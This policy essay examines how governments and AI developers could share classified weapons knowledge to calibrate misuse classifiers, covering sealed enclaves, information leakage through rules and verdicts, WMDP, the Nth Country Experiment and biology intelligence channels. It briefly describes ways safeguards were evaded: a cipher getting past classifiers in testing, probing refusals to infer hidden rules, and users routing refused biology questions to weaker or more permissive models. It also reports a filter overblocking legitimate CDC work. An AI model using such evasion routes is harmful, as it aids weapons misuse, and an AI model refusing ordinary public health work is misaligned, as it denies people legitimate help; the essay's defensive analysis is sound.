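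A closer equivalent for an AI developer would be a whole classifier that a government agency builds with its secret knowledge and seals in a hardware enclave at the company's data center. The classifier would scan conversations and return only a flag or a score, so the company would not see the rule behind it. Because the agency would not see the conversations, this would remove the privacy problem that led Anthropic to test its nuclear classifier on invented prompts.

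This arrangement would be slower and more expensive than SecureDNA's lookup, since the enclave would have to run a language model on every conversation it checked. The company would also struggle to correct the classifier's mistakes. When Anthropic's classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, staff could work out why by looking at the indicators. With a sealed classifier, they would have no way to find out why a harmless conversation was flagged. And if the company blocked every flagged conversation, users could gradually learn what triggered the classifier, however well the hardware protected it.

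Sealed tests have a milder version of this problem. Software can mark multiple-choice answers inside an enclave, but it takes an expert to judge whether a long technical answer would help a weapons builder. If the model's owner agrees to release the answers, the evaluator's own experts can read them outside the enclave. Otherwise, a second AI model would have to mark them inside, and someone with weapons knowledge would have to write its instructions and check its judgments beforehand.

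### Use with classified material

No published account of SecureDNA, hashmarks or the enclave pilots describes using classified information. The 2026 pilots came closest, but their prompts were confidential only in that their owners had not released them. An intelligence agency could have used one of these methods without announcing it.

A classified computer system like the one NNSA used to test Claude has one clear advantage over an enclave because the agency controls the building, the machines and the people, and does not depend on a commercial chip to keep its questions secret. Before a developer could use an enclave for everyday safeguards, officials would have to accept that sealed hardware in a commercial data center protects classified information well enough, even with uncleared staff nearby.

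## Must whoever draws the line hold the dangerous knowledge?

SecureDNA can hide its list of hazards from the companies that screen orders against it, but its curators still have to know which pieces of DNA belong on the list. Every safeguard against weapons misuse needs someone to make this kind of decision, which suggests the following argument:

1. A precise line separates harmful details from harmless ones.
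2. Placing the line requires knowing which details are harmful.
3. A more precise line therefore requires more people who hold the dangerous knowledge, or more knowledge in each of them.

Anthropic built a nuclear classifier that did well in testing, apparently without receiving any secrets. At least one step in the argument must therefore be weaker than it looks, so society may not have to choose between crude safeguards and widely shared secrets.

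### Where the argument is weak

The first step assumes that each detail is harmful or harmless by itself, but facts that are harmless separately can become secret in combination. The harm also depends on who is asking, since a fact that is useless to a student may be the one that an engineer in a state weapons program lacks. A perfectly precise line would therefore have to account for combinations and people, which would require even more knowledge than the argument supposes.

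But a safeguard can block or flag a whole subject instead of sorting individual details. The Energy Department's published presumptions also sort nuclear information by subject. For example, they treat most properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperatures and pressures as unclassified, without giving any secret values.

The second step is closer to the truth, but it equates knowing that a question is dangerous with knowing the answer. An official who knows that several weapons programs failed because of a certain manufacturing problem can put that problem on a list of warning signs without knowing how anyone solved it. Somebody with deeper knowledge must have established that the problem mattered, but the person who writes the list may need only the conclusion.

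The third step does not follow from the other two. One expert can make a line more precise by judging more examples, which takes more time but doesn't reveal the secret to anyone new. The number of experts needed depends more on how many subjects the safeguard covers. The Energy Department's regulation lets the people who classify documents work only in subjects where they have expertise, so a safeguard covering several parts of a weapons program would probably need several of them. They already know the secrets, so an agency can lend them to the project without telling anyone new.

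### Who needs to know what

The argument also treats drawing a line as one job, but doing so involves at least four, which different people have usually done: knowing the hazard, writing the rule, building the safeguard and checking it.

| Case | Knew the hazard | Wrote the rule | Built or ran the safeguard | Checked it | What the builder received | What the builder learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
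| Nuclear classifier | NNSA | NNSA | Anthropic | NNSA (test prompts), Anthropic (real traffic) | Indicators, example prompts, checked labels | Which subjects are concerning |
| Anthropic's biology safeguards | Anthropic, as far as is known | Anthropic | Anthropic | CAISI and UK AISI | Reports of ways around the safeguards | Where its software failed |
| OpenAI's o1 evaluation | Specialists without access to secrets | OpenAI | OpenAI | Additional experts, for the highest ratings | Every conversation and rating | What experts could tell it without using secrets |
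| Cyber-threat pilot | NSA | NSA | Internet providers | Carnegie Mellon | Secret signatures | The secrets themselves |
| Bird flu papers | The two research groups | NSABB | HHS, which never set up the channel | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| SecureDNA | Its curators | Its curators | DNA companies | Outside researchers, for the cryptography | A yes or no for each piece of DNA | Whether an order matches |

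The first job fully requires holding the dangerous knowledge. In every case, somebody had to know the hazard, and a safeguard could be no better than that person's knowledge.

People who build safeguards need much less. The internet providers had to hold real secrets because their filters looked for exact addresses and pieces of files, but Anthropic needed only descriptions of the subjects that should raise concern, and DNA companies do not need even those.

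Writing the rule falls between these two. In the nuclear, cyber and DNA cases, the people who knew the hazard also wrote the rule, because anyone else would have had to ask them about almost every line. A developer could avoid a written rule by training a classifier on examples that officials had labeled. If NNSA labeled 3,000 invented conversations, the classifier could learn much of the pattern even if nobody wrote it down. But the developer would then know even less about what the examples had left out.

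Whether people checking safeguards need secret knowledge depends on what they check. CAISI and UK AISI needed no secret knowledge of biology to show that a cipher got past Anthropic's classifiers, but only someone who knows the hazard can tell whether the policies behind the classifiers omit a dangerous subject.

The Energy Department divides the work in a similar way for its own documents. A few senior officials decide what is secret and issue guides, and trained classifiers, some of whom work for contractors, apply the guides to individual documents. When no guide or marked source document covers a case, the question goes back to the director of the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to find out whether existing guidance settles it, and new rulings are due within 90 days. A chatbot has to respond right away, so its developer has to decide in advance what the safeguard should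 do when a conversation falls outside the rule.

### The trade between precision and disclosure

Even if nobody tells the builder a secret, the rule itself may reveal one. Suppose a bakery keeps one detail of its rye bread recipe secret: the dough has to rest for 14 hours. The bakery asks an AI company to stop its chatbot from helping rivals copy the loaf. Before the rivals see the rule, they think any whole number of hours from 1 to 24 is equally likely.

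The bakery can choose how many resting times to block, as long as 14 hours is among them. The table shows, in bits, how much someone learns from reading the rule. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The example assumes that the public asks about each of the 24 possible resting times equally often.

| Resting times blocked | Share of resting-time questions blocked | What a reader of the rule learns |
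|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 12 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 6 | 25% | 2 bits |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3 bits |
| 1 | About 4% | About 4.6 bits, the whole secret |

Each time the bakery halves the number of blocked questions, it gives away one more bit of information. The most precise rule barely affects other bakers but gives away the missing line of the recipe. Blocking every question about bread would hide even the fact that resting time matters, but would make the chatbot useless to anyone who bakes.

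The writer of the rule also has to know more as the rule becomes more precise. Someone who knows only that the right resting time is more than 12 hours can write the rule that blocks 12 times, but only someone who knows the exact time can be sure of writing the rule that blocks just that one.

The Energy Department makes the same compromise with some of its information. It presumes that the yields of specific weapons are Restricted Data but that the yield range of an American nuclear test is unclassified. The Code of Federal Regulations gives "less than 20 kilotons" as an example of such a range, which lets the public discuss a test without learning its exact yield.

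A developer can ease the trade-off by keeping the rule private, as NNSA and Anthropic did with the indicators. However, users can discover part of a private rule if the safeguard visibly blocks answers. A rival baker could ask the chatbot about each of the 24 resting times and see which ones it refused to discuss. If the safeguard only flagged the conversation for later review and the chatbot answered as usual, the baker would learn nothing about the rule, but might get the recipe before anyone reviewed the conversation. Precise rules are therefore safer for silent monitoring than for blocking, if the answers themselves do little immediate harm.

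### Why officials avoid marking answers right or wrong

An official who judges a technical answer can reveal more than a rule would. If a rival guesses that a bakery rests its dough for 14 hours and an employee agrees, the employee has revealed the secret. Refusing to comment only on correct guesses would also reveal which ones are correct, so the employee has to refuse to comment on any guess, even an obviously wrong one.

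The Energy Department's no-comment rule forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming information in the open literature, and it has broadened over time. An earlier version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (1997), applied to classified information in the public domain. The current version also covers information that a person only suspects is classified. According to training slides from EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, the policy is not meant to stop employees from discussing their work altogether.

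#### The Progressive case

The government faced this problem in court in 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had an economics degree, five college courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. He had pieced the article together over six months by visiting weapons facilities with the Energy Department's permission and interviewing people who worked for the government.

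The department told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court to stop them from publishing it. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979, finding that publication could cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the same test if the government tries to classify AI research.

To get the injunction, the government had to explain why the article was dangerous, and its explanation suggested that Morland was right. In April, scientists at the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government had tacitly acknowledged that Morland's design was largely correct. They wrote that nobody could have deduced this from unclassified information. The statements that worried them included one the defense secretary made under oath.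 The Energy Department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley published it in June.

Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had found another way to get the department to confirm a guess. He ran a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, and the winner would be the first entrant whose design the department classified. In September 1979, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter in which Hansen described what he had worked out from public sources, and the government dropped its case. Morland's article appeared in November, and a month later he published corrections based partly on information he had gathered during the trial.

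A chatbot that refused to give a technical answer only when the answer was correct would work much like Hansen's competition, except that anyone could try as often as they liked. A developer can avoid this by having the chatbot refuse to give both right and wrong answers on the same subject.

### How much 300 verdicts can reveal

NNSA gave Anthropic verdicts when it checked whether the labels on the test conversations were right. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, however cleverly someone chooses the question, so 300 verdicts, about the size of Anthropic's test, carry at most 300 bits, or about as much as 38 characters of ordinary computer text.

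The actual amount is usually lower, because a verdict the developer expected carries little information. If the probability of a "yes" is *p*, the verdict carries on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. If Anthropic was 95% sure that NNSA would agree with each label, each verdict would carry about 0.29 bits on average, and all 300 would carry about 86.

This limit covers only the verdicts, not the indicators, the example prompts or the rest of NNSA's feedback, which could easily reveal more than a yes or no if it included reasons. More rounds of testing also raise the limit, so five rounds of 300 new prompts each could reveal up to 1,500 bits.

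Even a few yes-or-no answers can be very damaging if they address the right question. Twenty are enough to pick one item out of about a million, and five would be enough to find the bakery's resting time. An agency therefore needs to limit what its verdicts are about as well as how many it gives.

#### Verdicts on subjects and verdicts on correctness

Suppose one test prompt claims that the dough should rest for 14 hours and another claims 9. If the bakery's employee says only whether each prompt is about the secret part of the recipe, the answer is yes both times, whatever the correct time is, so a rival can't learn the time from the answers. If the employee says whether each claim is correct, the answers differ, and a rival can learn the correct time from them.

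Marking a subject as concerning reveals that it matters, and reveals more when the subject is narrower. If the employee marked questions about resting times as concerning and questions about oven temperatures as harmless, a rival would know which part of the recipe to study. Officials who label nuclear conversations have to keep the subjects fairly broad for the same reason.

The label "harmful" can also blur the difference between the two kinds of verdict. A chatbot's wrong answer about a weapon helps a builder less than a right one, so a conscientious expert might mark only the right answer as harmful, which would confirm that it is right. Anthropic describes its test items as both prompts and exchanges, so some of them may have included answers. NNSA's staff could have avoided the problem by labeling each item by its subject, whether or not the answer was correct. The classifier would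 then flag some wrong answers too, but that is a minor drawback, since a person who gets a wrong answer about a weapon may still be worth noticing.

### Lines drawn by outsiders

If people without access to government secrets can draw a good enough line, developers may not need the government's help. Two projects, sixty years apart, show how much outsiders can do.

#### The WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions for measuring what AI models know about dangerous subjects in biology, chemistry and computer security. The version published later that year has 3,668. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop, and nuclear weapons are not among the three subject areas.

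The WMDP benchmark's questions test proxies for dangerous knowledge because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, red is directly hazardous, and yellow, which the benchmark tests, is a precursor, neighbor or component of something red. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the project with the company Scale AI, reports in its summary, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that the developers left especially hazardous questions out of the public set and followed export control law with advice from lawyers.

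Anyone can therefore use WMDP without learning much that is dangerous, but its writers had to know where the hazardous knowledge lay to write questions close to it. The project separated the people who held that knowledge from the people who used the benchmark, much as NNSA's indicators did, but without depending on a government agency.

The developers also used the withheld hazardous questions to check the public proxies. They tested "unlearning", a method of removing knowledge from a trained model, and found that after a model unlearned the proxies, it also did worse on the withheld questions. This is good evidence that the proxies are related to the hazards the developers had in mind. It can't show whether they missed any hazards, and nobody outside the project can inspect the withheld questions.

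Later researchers found that some of the questions were too easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) dropped the biology questions that three other models could all answer from the four choices alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273. If the three models had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions, but they were all right on about 400.

Models also score highly on the test now. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), four models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions and between 65% and 77% on the chemistry questions. Random guessing would score 25% on either set. Li and colleagues had warned that although a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, a high score does not prove that it is dangerous. Now that ordinary models get high scores, the test is much less useful for identifying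 which of them need stronger safeguards.

Developers and researchers still use WMDP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes its 408 chemistry questions but cautions that they don't test whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses the biology and computer security questions to compare ways of making small models unlearn. To judge practical help, some researchers have moved to harder tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) introduces one that requires models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures that experts have carried out themselves and that are not available online. These experts know things that a model could not have read, but their knowledge comes from laboratory practice and need not be a government secret.

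WMDP would make a crude rule for a safeguard classifier, because yellow knowledge includes much that researchers and students legitimately need. A classifier that flagged all of it would stop many harmless conversations. Li and colleagues recognized the same problem with unlearning and suggested giving the public a model without the knowledge and giving approved users, such as virologists, a model that retained it. This makes a crude line more tolerable but requires someone to decide which users qualify.

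#### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began to test whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the next country, whichever it was, that might get the bomb. Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid anything classified (National Security Archive, 2025).

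Because of the confirmation problem, the laboratory allowed only written communication between the physicists and the committee of insiders who oversaw the project. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, said this was meant to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Officials who advise AI developers face the same difficulty, because there are many more ways to reveal something in a meeting than on a form with two boxes.

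By the end of 1966, after three person-years of work, the physicists had a final design. They did not find out whether it would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been roughly the size of the one at Hiroshima.

The experiment is strong evidence that outsiders can work out dangerous knowledge, but weaker evidence that any outsider can. Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also only had to design a weapon on paper, not obtain the nuclear material or build anything.

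The laboratory gave the three physicists clearances at the start because any design they produced would be secret from the moment it existed. Afterwards, the government treated their success and their use of only public sources as unclassified facts. When the Energy Department later released the reports, it withheld even the list of publications the physicists had read. Each publication was available to anyone, but the list would have shown which ones were useful.

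The physicists thought they had one advantage over the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who built the first atomic bombs, because they knew from the beginning that a bomb was possible. That is only one bit of information, and the government gave later designers another by announcing that public sources were enough.

An AI developer could hire capable physicists to work out from public sources which subjects its safeguards should cover. They could probably draw a usable rough line fairly quickly, and make it more precise by working through the problems a weapons builder would face. But the more of those problems they solved, the more dangerous their notes would become. They also could not reliably tell which of their conclusions were right unless someone with access to the classified information checked them.

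## Whether biology should have a channel like the nuclear one

In biology, a developer can check many of its conclusions against published research, so government secrets may add less than they did for nuclear weapons. Several policy writers still want the US government to tell AI companies more, mostly intelligence about the people and states that might misuse AI, which companies cannot find in scientific journals.

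### Four proposals

Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has the most detailed plan. In July 2026, she proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where government and AI companies would share classified information with each other. She would start with biology, because there is relative agreement that AI will create biological risks, and add other subjects later.

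The government would share intelligence about how hostile groups and states try to acquire dangerous capabilities. Companies would share patterns of suspicious behavior, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs. The center would also run classified tests of models. Hersman expects companies to use what they learn to adjust their safeguards and design classifiers, so the center could do for biology much of what NNSA did for nuclear weapons.

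Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and limited to US citizens, so she proposes relying on a small core of cleared experts and giving others one-time access to particular secrets. Everyone else would get only the lower part of "tear line" reports, which put a version for wider sharing below the sensitive text. For example, the upper part might describe an intercepted message linking a virus laboratory to a weapons program, while the lower part might only advise companies to look closely at requests from that laboratory.

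*After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the White House make an existing body the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. That body is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI would supply classified intelligence, and CAISI would add what it learns from companies and outside testers. ODNI would then warn federal agencies and industry through channels at different classification levels. The memo is mainly about cybersecurity, where defenders need to hear about a weakness in time to fix it.

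The other two proposals are from 2025. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, recommends in a blog post called *Beyond Corporate Promises* that agencies share intelligence with AI companies, largely to protect the models from theft. It also says that CAISI and the national laboratories should "continue their work" on tests that use classified datasets to assess chemical and biological risks. This suggests that the tests had already begun, though the post describes none. The datasets would presumably stay with the government.

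*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, is mostly about companies sharing information with the government. It recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, with $59.2 million a year, and having officials plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary sharing proves inadequate. Hersman cites the report in support of the government sharing more with industry, but only a small part of it fits that use, the recommendation that AI companies join a planned center where operators of critical infrastructure would exchange information about AI security threats.

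| Proposal | Body in charge | What companies would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Hersman | A new center, host agency undecided | Threat intelligence, starting with biology |
| Rosen and Covino | ODNI, working with CAISI | Threat warnings at several classification levels |
| CSET | Several agencies, including CAISI and the national laboratories | Cyber-threat intelligence and, presumably, results of classified tests |
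| CNAS | CAISI, with Homeland Security running the new center | Information about AI security threats |

Hersman's tear-line products most closely resemble NNSA's risk indicators. She hoped agencies would set up her center as part of the partnerships with AI companies that President Trump's June memorandum called for, but the deadline for forming those partnerships passed in early October.

### What Anthropic could not tell about its users

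Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, contains a good example of missing intelligence. That May, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant proposed experiments that could make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful, though such research can also help scientists develop vaccines. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

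In an investigation, Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, but it could not tell what their research was for. Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

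Reading more conversations might not have settled the question. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons program, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist who doesn't know the purpose of a project cannot reveal it to a chatbot. An intelligence agency might know who funds the scientist's institute and who receives its results.

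Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, reviewed the report before publication. He told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic made a weaker claim, saying it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm. Officials with access to intelligence might have known whether Weber was right.

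In this case, the answer would not have changed much. The classifier had already blocked the request, and the users were breaking Anthropic's rules on location whatever their purpose. Intelligence might have mattered more in some of the other four biological cases in Anthropic's report:

- A researcher planned bird flu experiments with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help.
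- A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it.
- Two researchers worked on toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. The classifier let most of this through by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons. One of the two asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

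Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard for research like this, because the same conversation could contribute to a drug or a weapon. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has reason to trust. A government could help by warning the company about particular institutions. The warning would be most useful if a scientist wrote from a country where Claude is available, using a real name and university address, because Anthropic would have no violation of its location rules to act on.

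Even good intelligence would be incomplete, so a company could not treat an agency's silence about an institution as clearance. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Suppose that eight had some military potential and that two of those served a weapons program (both figures are invented). If a reviewer cannot tell the eight apart, each has a one in four chance of serving a weapons program. If an agency identifies one of the two, each of the other seven still has a one in seven chance.

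Intelligence agencies might gain more from a channel than the companies would. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities, and argues that AI companies see activity that governments do not. If so, the companies could offer information about that activity in return for intelligence.

### A filter that gets in the way of public health work

Press accounts describe the opposite problem, reporting that Anthropic's filter on the word "pathogen" hindered staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The accounts rely on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how serious this was or whether the filter depended on one word.

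However, Anthropic's advice to users shows that its filters do stop legitimate work. A help page about Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests avoiding biological topics where an application does not need them, which does not help people who study diseases. Users can also rephrase the question, send feedback or continue with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with different safeguards. The researcher who planned bird flu experiments used Sonnet 4, so the people Anthropic worries about can use this alternative too.

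Anthropic would not need secret information to fix a filter that reacts to the word "pathogen". Any microbiologist could explain that most questions containing the word are harmless, and CDC could provide a few hundred ordinary questions to test the filter on. Anthropic could also relax the filter for verified CDC staff. This cooperation became harder in 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CDC, told its employees to stop using Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*.

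A government could therefore help with both problems, but only the first requires classified information. Officials might be able to make the filter more precise by revealing that some alarming subject is useless to a weapons builder. But if that information leaked, weapons builders would learn which approaches to skip.

### The case against a channel

#### Expertise outside government

Much of the relevant expertise in biology is outside government, and officials have sometimes needed outside experts to brief them. Hersman and Nelson (2026) describe how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, visited a White House office building in 2023. He brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and said a chatbot had given him the recipe.

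Some proposals would give outsiders much of the work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments are underprepared for dangerous AI capabilities and calls for "biosecurity assurance infrastructure" before a crisis. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that the government define the safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce biological safeguards.

CNAS takes the opposite view, that a thorough assessment of weapons risks requires government expertise and classified data. This is probably too strong for biology, where so much of the research is public. But an outside biologist could not have told Anthropic whether the military institute was working on weapons. The evaluation of the NSA's cyber-threat signatures suggests that they added little to what large contractors already knew. That is a reason to measure what the government's information contributes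 before building a large institution around it.

#### Suspicion abroad

Other countries might mistake secret biological testing for weapons work, a risk that President Biden's 2024 memorandum recognized. The United States could not easily prove otherwise because, as CNAS notes, technical difficulties have limited verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. CSET warns that excessive secrecy about what AI models can do would risk "international mistrust and misunderstanding". Biopreparat also gives other governments a reason to doubt any program described as defensive.

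The objection applies mainly to tests in which officials secretly plan an attack with a model's help, as they might in Hersman's classified evaluations. It applies much less to sharing intelligence that agencies already have, which requires no new experiments. Inviting British testers to take part might reassure allies but probably not adversaries.

#### An advantage for a few companies

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the response to Anthropic's model should not concentrate control of AI, and expresses concern about "ever-tighter restrictions on access". A classified center could concentrate control even if nobody intended it. Its members would hear about threats first, get to know the officials who write the rules, and be able to advertise their safeguards as the best informed.

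Hersman recognizes that competition law may be a problem when leading companies pool information. She suggests that the center combine anonymized data itself, so that companies do not exchange it directly, and plan from the start for new members. Published entry criteria would also help. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a project that proposes such criteria for the "trusted partners" in the June 2026 order on testing AI models. But a small company without cleared staff or a secure room might still struggle to qualify.

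Some companies may not want to join. CNAS reports that a frontier developer received legal advice against working with the government on weapons assessments, because of possible liability and regulation. Hersman adds that sharing some findings could break export laws. She wants legal protection like that in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by November 1.

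#### Developers outside the channel

In the chikungunya case, the platform sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and modified the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. A better rule at Anthropic would only have changed which model answered the questions.

CNAS observes that once a leading model has a capability, foreign, cheaper or open-weight models (ones anyone can download) reliably acquire it soon after. Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Hersman would connect the center with Britain first and perhaps later with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which would still leave out China.

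A delay can be useful, though. The bird flu researcher had to use weaker models, and Anthropic thinks this substantially reduced how much help they got. The benefit lasts only while the models without good safeguards remain much weaker, so it supports a cheap channel that agencies can set up quickly more than an expensive one that takes years.

#### Theft

A company that held intelligence about weapons programs would be a more attractive target for spies. CSET wrote in 2025 that the most advanced models were already vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. Rosen and Covino say that capable states and criminals could exploit weak security at most frontier companies.

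Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba tried to copy Claude by using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect its answers, at a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day. This does not show that they could reach Anthropic's internal files, but someone who works for Anthropic could copy a document or record a meeting without breaking in.

Hersman would limit the damage by keeping the cleared group small and not spreading sensitive information widely within the companies, but tear-line products would still go to more people than the cleared group. If the warning about the virus laboratory leaked, the laboratory would learn that American intelligence was watching it, even if the leak did not reveal how.

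### Three possible designs

A channel for biology could work in at least three ways. The government could clear some company employees, write a list of indicators that it can share, or test models itself and tell the company only its conclusions.

Cleared employees are best at dealing with particular users and institutions. They could compare a flagged account with intelligence and recommend that the company ban it, watch it or leave it alone. But they could not put classified information into a classifier that runs on ordinary servers, or tell uncleared colleagues why a rule should change. They also could not handle many cases, because a reviewer who spends half an hour on each flagged account would get through about 16 in an eight-hour day.

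Developers can use an indicator list to calibrate the classifier itself, which can then apply the list to every conversation it monitors. This worked for nuclear weapons partly because NNSA could separate weapons development from civilian subjects. In biology, a list that included the subjects of the two toxin projects would flag a lot of ordinary drug research, but leaving those subjects out would mean missing both projects. The list could include warning signs about institutions, such as a civilian use given for work at a military laboratory, but Anthropic noticed that sign without help.

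A biological list might also go out of date faster. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says of the lists used to screen DNA orders that "static lists are insufficient" once novel organisms are relatively easy to design. It describes designing such organisms as considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems of the time. A list of conversation topics might last longer than a list of DNA sequences because it would be broader, but officials would still have to keep revising it.

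Government testers can help a company decide how strongly to protect a model. For example, they could judge whether the kind of help Opus 5 gave with the grant application would save a weapons program much time. They could also check the labels on test conversations, as NNSA did. But the company cannot tell from a verdict on a model which real users to worry about, and the testers would have to repeat the work for each new model. CAISI and UK AISI already do some biological testing, so this design would need the fewest new institutions.

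| | Cleared company staff | Shareable indicator list | Verdicts from government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can calibrate | Decisions about particular users and institutions | Which subjects a classifier flags | How much protection a model needs, and the labels on test conversations |
| Cannot calibrate | A classifier on ordinary servers | Judgments of intent, or subjects missing from the list | Daily decisions about real users |
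| Use of outside expertise | Limited to people with clearances | Outside biologists can help write and criticize it | Depends on whom the agency hires |
| Suspicion abroad | Low if staff only receive existing intelligence | Low | Highest, if testers plan attacks in secret |
| Advantage for a few companies | Large | Small, if any developer can get the list | Moderate, if testers have little time |
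| Foreign and open-weight developers | Mostly excluded | Could receive it, but users of an open-weight model can run it without the classifier | Testers can examine downloadable models without the developer's help |
| Loss if someone steals it | The secrets that staff hold | The list | The verdicts |

The last design has an advantage over the others with open-weight models. In September 2025, for instance, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although it was not about biology. Testing such a model can show how much protection an American company's safeguards still provide when a freely available alternative exists, but it does not make the tested model safer.

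Anthropic's cases suggest that biology needs a narrower channel than the nuclear one, for questions about institutions rather than dangerous subjects. Biologists outside government can write a reasonable first list of dangerous subjects from the published literature, and government testers can check it. In those cases, it was harder to determine who the users were working for, and a list of subjects doesn't help with that. A few cleared employees could ask an agency about an institution without naming any user, which would respect Hersman's limit on identifiable logs. The agency would reply with a warning or decline to comment. Some warnings would be wrong, and a laboratory that lost access to Claude because of one could not see the evidence or dispute it.
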